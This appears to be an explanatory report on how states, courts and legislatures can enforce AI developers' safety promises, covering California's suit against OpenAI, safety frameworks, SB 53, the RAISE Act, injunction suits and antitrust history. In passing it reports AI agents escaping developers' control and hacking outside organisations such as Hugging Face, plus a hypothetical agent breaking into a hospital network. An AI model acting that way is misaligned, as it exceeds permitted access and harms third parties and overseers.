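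Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the state's investigative power let Bonta learn of the 80 incidents before suing, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to sue before it can demand documents. But he could not get the details by asking, and if a company resists a subpoena, the state has to ask a judge to enforce it. The lawsuit gives his office another way to get the details, through discovery.

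OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The day the suit was filed, OpenAI also announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this as a pilot, with a secure on-site workplace for the assessors and rules on what they may publish. The assessors may well learn more than a state lawyer could, but OpenAI invited them voluntarily and no law requires it to let them stay.

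The case has barely begun. In his November 22 newsletter, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No later filing appears to have drawn public attention.

Bonta could have brought both claims against a developer that had never been a charity. The suit therefore tests the state's general powers over business, and California has yet to test the memorandum in court.

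### How well OpenAI has kept the agreement

Not For Private Gain published the fullest public account of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, two months before the lawsuit. The coalition reviewed 20 commitments.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice |
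| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the first annual report |

"Presumed compliant" is the largest group, and it mostly means that the coalition saw no sign of a breach. For example, nothing about the timing or content of the meetings is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they involve close questioning or are only a formality. The doubts about compliance with the mission-only rule are also weaker than they look, because the Hugging Face incident suggests that OpenAI was careless but does not prove that directors put profit before safety.

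Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board on September 9 settled one of the two open items, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because most of the Foundation's directors still serve on both boards. It also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own shares, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Charity regulators have long watched for such conflicts of interest, although a conflict does not show that a deal's price was unfair.

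The two assessments disagree about whether OpenAI's mission has changed. Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring, while OpenAI Report Card accuses the company of quietly dropping safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. They may be describing different texts, since the memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI can still describe its purpose differently elsewhere.

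Both assessments come from critics. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the coalition's report, also represents the plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund suit against OpenAI and its rivals. But his coalition credited OpenAI where it found compliance, which makes its doubts more believable.

OpenAI could naturally reply with its annual report, but it does not seem to have published one, although a year had passed since the restructuring by late October 2026. The company could argue that the report is not late, since the memorandum sets no date for it. The coalition wants the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, what staff the committee has and when it learned of the incidents, but the memorandum requires none of these details.

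### Whether two state offices can keep up

Bonta agreed to the restructuring "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him, and his office still depends on the company for most of what it knows. If OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, it could not have told California about the attack at a quarterly meeting, however honest it was.

The offices are also small for the task. Eight lawyers from Bonta's department appear on the complaint against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Foundation must pay for experts when it proposes to sell control, but not when the state investigates a dangerous test. Both states elect their attorneys general, so a successor could lose interest in a case that takes years.

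Both states also have money at stake. The California Attorney General's memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), issued when the deal was done, lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises on safety. The promise to stay has an exception for the directors' duties and the mission, so OpenAI could threaten to leave if the state pressed too hard. Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there.

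Congress could also weaken the states through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Bonta was among 36 attorneys general who opposed one such proposal for AI in November 2025, according to a press release from the California Attorney General. A ban on state AI laws might not affect charity supervision, which also covers organizations such as museums, but it could put at risk legal claims about how a developer tests its models.

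Despite all this, California sued OpenAI 385 days after signing the memorandum, over an incident that had already brought the company a great deal of bad publicity. The state had been eager to keep OpenAI, so its economic interest evidently did not decide the matter. OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may give the attorneys general back some of their influence, because investors will want to know what a state might do to the company. In June, days after OpenAI confidentially filed for the sale, 42 attorneys general were already investigating its treatment of users and children, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. A company rich enough to do without new investors would have less reason to care what the attorneys general might do.

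Acting quickly enough is a harder problem. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI's public disclosure, which is quick for a complex investigation but longer than Larkfield's ninety-day training run. OpenAI slowed some of its training over the summer but restarted its largest run on August 28, before California opened its investigation.

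## Whether a company's public pledges can be enforced

OpenAI's promises to California bind it because it made them to a state official in return for something it wanted. AI developers make most other safety promises on their own websites, to nobody in particular. One of the most ambitious is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

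In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited this promise and its cap on investors' returns as evidence of good incentives. The cap has since gone, and the status of the promise is unclear. In April, after OpenAI issued new principles, Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website when Not For Private Gain checked in September.

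### A rival laboratory goes to court

Suppose a fictional laboratory, Northmoor, has an excellent safety record and a 60% chance of building AGI within eighteen months. That meets the Charter's example of a "typical" trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI keeps competing, and Northmoor sues.

In a *contract*, each side normally has to give or promise something, and the terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. A public statement can create a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the remedy, caught influenza and sued, and England's Court of Appeal made the company pay.

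The smoke ball advertisement specified what readers had to do and what they would receive. OpenAI's Charter doesn't require anything of Northmoor, which would have tried to build AGI anyway. A judge would also struggle to decide what OpenAI owed. "Assisting" could mean lending ten engineers or handing over every chip. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", and courts rarely enforce an agreement to reach an agreement later.

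OpenAI could also deny that Northmoor was ahead. Sam Altman said in August 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Even a definite promise might conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals not to compete.

*Promissory estoppel* can make up for the missing exchange by protecting someone who reasonably relied on a clear promise and suffered a loss as a result. If Northmoor had cancelled a $2 billion chip order because it expected to use OpenAI's chips, it could show a loss but would still have to persuade a judge that relying on one paragraph of a charter was reasonable.

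Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, had a stronger case in *Local 1330 v. U.S. Steel* (1980) and lost. They argued that they had worked harder because managers promised to keep two mills open as long as the mills made a profit. The federal appeals court ruled against them largely because the mills were unprofitable under the company's accounting method, although they were profitable under the workers' method. OpenAI's conditions are vaguer than profit. Even if Northmoor won, the judge might award only the cost of cancelling the order, since courts can limit the remedy in estoppel cases to what fairness requires.

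### Promises made to a state for the public's benefit

California's attorney general is better placed than Northmoor to enforce the Charter. Not For Private Gain points out that the restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In return, California promised not to object to the restructuring, which supplies the exchange that a contract requires. The attorney general would still need to show that adopting the Charter means keeping each promise in it, and a judge would have just as much trouble with the vague wording.

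Northmoor, or a worried citizen, might try to enforce the same agreement as a *third-party beneficiary*, an outsider whom the parties to a contract meant to benefit. The California Supreme Court made this difficult in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974). Several companies had taken federal money and promised in return to train and hire disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. Residents who never got the jobs sued and lost. The court reasoned that the government had wanted to improve the neighbourhood, not to give each resident a legal claim, and that the contracts had their own procedure for refunds. Since the people who were supposed to get those jobs couldn't sue, someone suing as a member of "all of humanity" has little chance.

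### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5. States have their own similar laws, and Florida and California have sued OpenAI under theirs.

Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI misled reasonable consumers, for instance by leaving the promise on its website after deciding not to keep it, and that the promise mattered to their choices. Few people choose ChatGPT because its maker might one day stop competing, so the FTC could find it hard to prove that the promise mattered.

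The usual result of a successful case is an order to stop misleading people. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order against further misrepresentations, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC can therefore turn a loose pledge into a binding order, though Facebook's penalty came seven years after the settlement. OpenAI could obey such an order by deleting the promise. Deleting it might breach OpenAI's agreement with California, if the agreement covers the Charter as it stood in 2025.

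Securities-fraud law lets investors sue over false statements that mattered to their decision to buy or sell, but courts tend to treat ethical commitments as aspirations. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, who had publicly championed the company's ethics code, resigned for breaking it. In 2017 the federal appeals court for California ruled against them because a code describes how people ought to behave and does not guarantee that they will.

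OpenAI's investors would also have little reason to complain if the company kept competing, since they would profit from it. They would be more likely to sue if OpenAI honoured the Charter, stopped work and wiped out the value of their shares without warning them that it might. When OpenAI sells shares to the public, securities law will give it a reason to explain what the promise still means, but no reason to keep it.

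### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI's safety policies are more specific than its Charter. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it needs before proceeding. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

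| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous models | OpenAI halts development until it has specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
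| Smallest harm in scope | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Not among the three categories that OpenAI tracks | Covered, with an approach still at an early stage |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one and doubts that OpenAI is committed to what the newer one leaves out. That description is fair for the first three rows of the table. The first row matters most, because a developer could gain a decisive advantage from a model it never releases. But the description doesn't fit the last two rows, where the legal document is broader.

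When OpenAI (2026) published the second document, it explained why it has two. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This is a sensible way to organise compliance, and Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in separate documents. But it leaves OpenAI's promise to halt development in a document that it can break without a set penalty. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives their lawyers a reason to promise less, so OpenAI might have cut the promise if it had been forced to use a single document.

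The promise to halt was soon tested. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused many of Astra's workloads until they met stricter security requirements. By September 1, when *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company had already restarted its largest training run, and the framework still contained no safeguards for models at that level.

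*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI was improvising. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the safeguards, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption, in its public announcements, although it had meant to update the framework before any model reached that level. The framework lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are good enough. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a model, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A judge asked to enforce the halt would find that OpenAI had kept most of the important decisions for itself.

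### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

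Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the company's argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore turned some of its stricter standards into recommendations for the whole industry. A later revision made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

Anthropic still makes one narrower promise. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This covers the approach to a decisive advantage better than OpenAI's Charter does. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

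Anthropic can also change the policy again. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Being consulted doesn't give the trustees a veto, but they have influence because they can elect most of the board. A new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes were small. For example, after finishing a 2024 round of tests three days late, the company disclosed the lapse and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

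Some people relied on the old promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and inviting outsiders to hold it accountable. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job to join Anthropic after hearing the same assurances would have some of what an estoppel claim requires.

*Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) suggests how that claim might end. The telephone company had told its managers that it would keep a job security policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It later ended the policy without showing such a change. The California Supreme Court allowed this, holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, if doing so does not take away benefits employees have already earned. Anthropic had openly reserved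 the right to revise its policy, so the engineer's case would probably be weaker than the managers'.

### A contract to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a pledge that would be legally binding from the start. An AI company would agree to donate a large part of any profits so great that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them, and it would agree before anyone knew which company would earn them. The donation would be due once profits passed a set share of the world's total economic output, so the threshold would rise as the economy grew.

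The share the company gives away rises with its profits, as in an income tax. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and the clause takes nothing from the first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, 20% between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and 50% above that. A company earning $500 billion would owe $4 billion. A company earning $5 trillion, about what the US federal government collects in a year, would owe $9 billion on the second band and $800 billion on the third, for a total of about 16% of its profit.

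O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that American corporate law probably allows directors to promise away stockholders' money like this, because courts have long accepted corporate philanthropy and rarely second-guess directors' business judgement. A company that signs early gives up only a small chance of an enormous sum, and it may gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments. Once it has signed a proper contract, it owes the donation as a debt.

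The company could still reduce what it owes by reinvesting its revenue or moving profits to an affiliate outside the contract. Careful drafting can prevent some of this, but probably not all of it over several decades. Investors may also prefer a rival that has not signed such a contract.

Collecting the money may be harder still. The debt falls due only when the company is earning more than most governments, so a court would have to enforce the clause when the company is best able to resist. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was another way of diverting extreme profits from stockholders, but the company removed it in its 2025 restructuring, long before the cap could have produced a windfall on that scale.

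### Writing a pledge that a court could enforce

OpenAI could turn its stop-and-assist promise into something a judge could apply. The right-hand column gives invented terms for doing so.

| | The Charter | An enforceable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Nobody in particular | Three named laboratories and an independent charity |
| Trigger | A "value-aligned" project that "comes close" to AGI | Two of three named evaluators certify that a laboratory has passed listed capability and safety tests |
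| Duty | Stop competing and start assisting | Halt training runs above a set size within 14 days and lend the laboratory 20% of OpenAI's computing power |
| Remedy | None | An injunction, plus $50 million a day from a fund that an outside bank already holds |
| Amendment | No outside consent required | Written consent of everyone entitled to sue |

The daily payment would have to be based on a measure such as the market price of the computing power withheld, because courts refuse to enforce agreed sums that are out of proportion to the likely loss. Depositing the money in a bank beforehand, as the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company said it had done, would mean that nobody has to collect it from a company that has become too powerful to sue. Because the fund would only compensate for a breach, the contract could also require the firms that run OpenAI's data centres to cut off the training run once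 the evaluators had certified that the trigger had been met.

If the terms were rigid, the tests might be out of date by the time they mattered, and a company could be bound to help a laboratory that had since become reckless. Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would also remain. Several developers could meet that objection by making the same pledge to one another, with a government's approval to avoid breaking antitrust law. Each developer would make its promise in return for the others', which would supply the exchange that contract law requires, and each would have the right to sue and a commercial reason to do so.

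## Statutes, penalties and injunctions against an AI developer

Legislatures can bind a developer even if it has made no promises. So far, the main American statutes on frontier AI, in California and New York, mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Neither requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

### What the law requires in December 2026

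Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. Employees can bring their own claims if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

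Under SB 53, the public learns little about models that a developer keeps for its own use. Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an internal model were about to give its owner a decisive advantage, outsiders would depend on that office to notice.

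New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). They must report a serious incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue them, but private citizens cannot, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. A new office in the state's financial regulator will write detailed rules and help enforce the act.

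The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market and exempts much of the research and testing done before release. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Euronews.

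Under tort law, which predates AI, victims could also sue a developer for compensation, arguing that it was negligent or sold a defective product. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay, and compulsory insurance might not cover the rest. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

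Criminal law adds the threat of prison, but serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If Larkfield's AI agents broke into a hospital's network and nobody at Larkfield had meant them to, prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone of hacking.

### How quickly a developer earns back its fine

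SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes, and one with $100 billion takes in that much in about five. The table compares the caps for the $50 billion company.

| Law | Highest penalty | Time to take in that sum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
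| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

Revenue overstates how easily a developer can pay penalties, because developers spend heavily on chips and staff, but investors can make up the difference. Anthropic planned to sell shares worth up to $64.35 billion in November, according to a companion report to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The full amount would cover 64,350 maximum penalties under SB 53.

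A judge could also multiply the penalty by treating one course of conduct as many violations. If each day of Larkfield's ninety-day training run counted as a separate breach of its framework, the maximum penalty would reach $90 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than sixteen hours.

The European maximum for the same company is $1.5 billion and rises with its turnover. But the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover, so a company whose revenue is about to multiply faces a maximum based on the earlier, lower figure. If Larkfield expected a forbidden model to earn $200 billion over five years, a $1.5 billion fine would take less than 1% of the gain, even if the fine were certain.

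### The suit to stop frontier development

A judge can use an injunction to forbid conduct instead of making the developer pay for it. The four nonprofits that sued in San Francisco in November, including the consumer group Public Citizen, want two injunctions. According to EconoTimes, one would bar the five developers from building or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research on more capable AI.

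California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs borrow other laws, so a business practice that breaks almost any of them can count as unfair competition. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
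- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and the harm that future models could do.

To meet the statute's requirement of lost money or property, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, the Associated Press reported. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's referral policy. The AI companies can answer that a group founded to campaign about AI does not divert resources by campaigning about it.

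Proving the danger will be harder. The complaint relies heavily on executives' warnings, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to deny the risk, but Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole. A judge has to decide whether these companies' next models are likely enough to cause harm, and whether stopping five developers would prevent that harm while others carried on.

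The companies could also argue that California's legislature has considered frontier AI and chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. SB 53 regulates frontier development without expressly permitting it, so this defence may fail, but a cautious judge could reasonably cite it to leave the matter to lawmakers.

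A judge who accepted the plaintiffs' case would still have to write an order that the companies could follow. A new model might be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at writing software, so the order would need a test for "more capable". It would also have to cover developers that connect several permitted models into a stronger system.

The nonprofits may be unable to afford a preliminary injunction. California generally requires private plaintiffs who win one to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. If a six-month pause cost the five companies $10 billion, the four nonprofits could hardly guarantee even 1% of that. A state does not have to provide security, so an attorney general is a much more practical plaintiff in an emergency.

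Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed a response by the next day. OpenAI might argue along the lines of its reply to a similar request from Florida, when its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry.

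A voluntary pause gives a judge less reason to act urgently, although the company can end it at any time. The nonprofits have partly answered the other objection by suing five developers together. In a separate suit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit are accused of the opposite, illegally agreeing to slow down. An injunction would help them in that suit, because obeying the same judge is not an agreement between rivals.

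Florida filed its request in a Highlands County court on September 28, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Claims Journal reported that it was still pending 45 days later, half the length of Larkfield's training run. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

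### Federal power to block a model

Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent checks, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
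- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to constrain a developer that gains its advantage in private. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, which would help the hospital in the hacking example.

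A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The developer would still control the switch, so carrying out the order would depend on the developer's staff or on officials who could reach the machines.

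### Why approval beforehand may work better than punishment

Suppose an AI developer expects to gain $20 billion by releasing a forbidden model and would face a $60 billion fine. If the state has a 50% chance of collecting, the expected fine is $30 billion, and the developer does better by obeying. But if the model made the developer powerful enough to cut that chance to 10%, the expected fine would fall to $6 billion. The state would then need a fine of more than $200 billion to deter the release, and no fine would be large enough if the state could no longer collect anything.

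A requirement of prior approval lets the state confront Larkfield while the state is still stronger. It also means that delay disadvantages the developer, because Larkfield has to wait while the regulator decides, whereas it can keep training during a suit for an injunction.

Larkfield could go ahead without asking for approval. Its bank and data centre would then know it had none, without having to interpret a safety framework or predict how a judge would rule, so both would find it easier to refuse to help.

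If a rule requires approval only for public release, a developer could finish training a model and use it for research for months before asking permission. If that could give the developer an advantage nobody could later reverse, the state would need to require approval before internal use, and perhaps before training.

Prior approval has serious drawbacks. A regulator might hold back a model that would speed up medical research, or slow careful developers while a foreign rival caught up. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation because it fears losing ground to China. The regulator could also approve a dangerous model by mistake, so courts would still need the power to act afterwards.

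Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for Larkfield to complete six consecutive ninety-day training runs. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting models would begin almost immediately, so for most of that period safety would depend heavily on one official's willingness to act.

### Who controls the regulator

The three bills that would let a regulator block AI models would all put that regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. A president could press the secretary to approve a favoured company's model or block a rival's. If the government wanted a decisive advantage for itself, it could use the same power to choose which company builds the model.

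Congress has sometimes tried to protect regulators by creating commissions whose members the president may remove only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. That protection was already in doubt in September 2025, when the Supreme Court let President Trump keep Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case makes little difference to these bills, because cabinet secretaries have never had such protection.

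State enforcers provide some protection, since a president cannot dismiss California's attorney general. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike proposals earlier in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft in June would have suspended state laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would have both created a power to block models and overridden state AI laws.

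Congress has enacted neither, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to override the statute.

The White House also relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no penalty for breaking it, EconoTimes notes. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's informal approach to releases into law.

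### Weakening a law before having to break it

A developer with enough political influence may not need to defy a statute, because it may be able to get the bill blocked or weakened first. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. Before lawmakers passed SB 53, they cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm.

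New York weakened its law in a similar way. Its legislature originally sought penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to KnowTheTech's *New York's RAISE Act*. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. The final law also omits a ban, included in the version lawmakers passed in June 2025, on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That omission matters more than the lower penalties, because even $30 million is about five hours' revenue for the company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

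Companies that campaign for safety also lobby. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A court could not block such lobbying, because asking legislators for a weaker law is legal.

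The companies do not always get what they want. California passed SB 53 a year after the veto, and the federal bills became stricter after AI agents began breaking into outside organisations. But in September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. A strict law would also be hard to repeal, because that too would take both houses and usually the president's signature. A developer therefore has most to gain from lobbying before such a law passes. After that, persuading officials not to enforce the law might be easier than getting it repealed.

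## How courts have fared against dominant companies

Some dominant companies have been taken to court under laws they could neither block nor repeal. In the United States, the main such law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolisation. A company violates this ban only if it has monopoly power and uses unfair methods to get or keep that power. An AI developer that gained a decisive advantage simply by building better models might therefore not violate it.

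The defendants in these cases were all weaker than the state. The English East India Company had an army, so it is a closer precedent for a company that could fight the officials sent to enforce a judgment.

### Five antitrust cases

| Company and its power | Length of the case | Remedy | Compliance | Did its power fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil: about 90% of US oil refining at its peak | November 1906 to May 1911, 4.5 years | Division into 34 companies | Yes, within months | Slowly, and the fall began before the judgment |
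| AT&T: most US telephone calls | November 1974 to January 1984, 9 years | Separation of its local telephone companies | Yes, after a settlement in 1982 | Yes. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to under half by the late 1990s |
| Microsoft: over 90% of PC operating systems | May 1998 to November 2002, 4.5 years | A break-up order in 2000, reversed in 2001, then rules on conduct | Yes, with long delays | Not on PCs, but it missed the move to smartphones |
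| Google: about 90% of US searches | October 2020 to now, over 6 years | No break-up. Limits on contracts and a duty to share data | In dispute | Not by September 2025 |
| Meta: about 30% of time spent on competing apps, by the court's measure | December 2020 to November 2025, almost 5 years, with an appeal pending | None, because Meta won | Nothing to comply with | Somewhat, because of TikTok |

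Standard Oil had escaped an earlier order. In 1892 Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the trust through which John D. Rockefeller and his partners ran dozens of firms. The partners announced that they were dissolving the trust, but they kept control through shared ownership. In 1899 they moved the business into a holding company in New Jersey, which had recently legalized that structure. The US Supreme Court's 1911 judgment applied nationwide, so moving to another state no longer helped.

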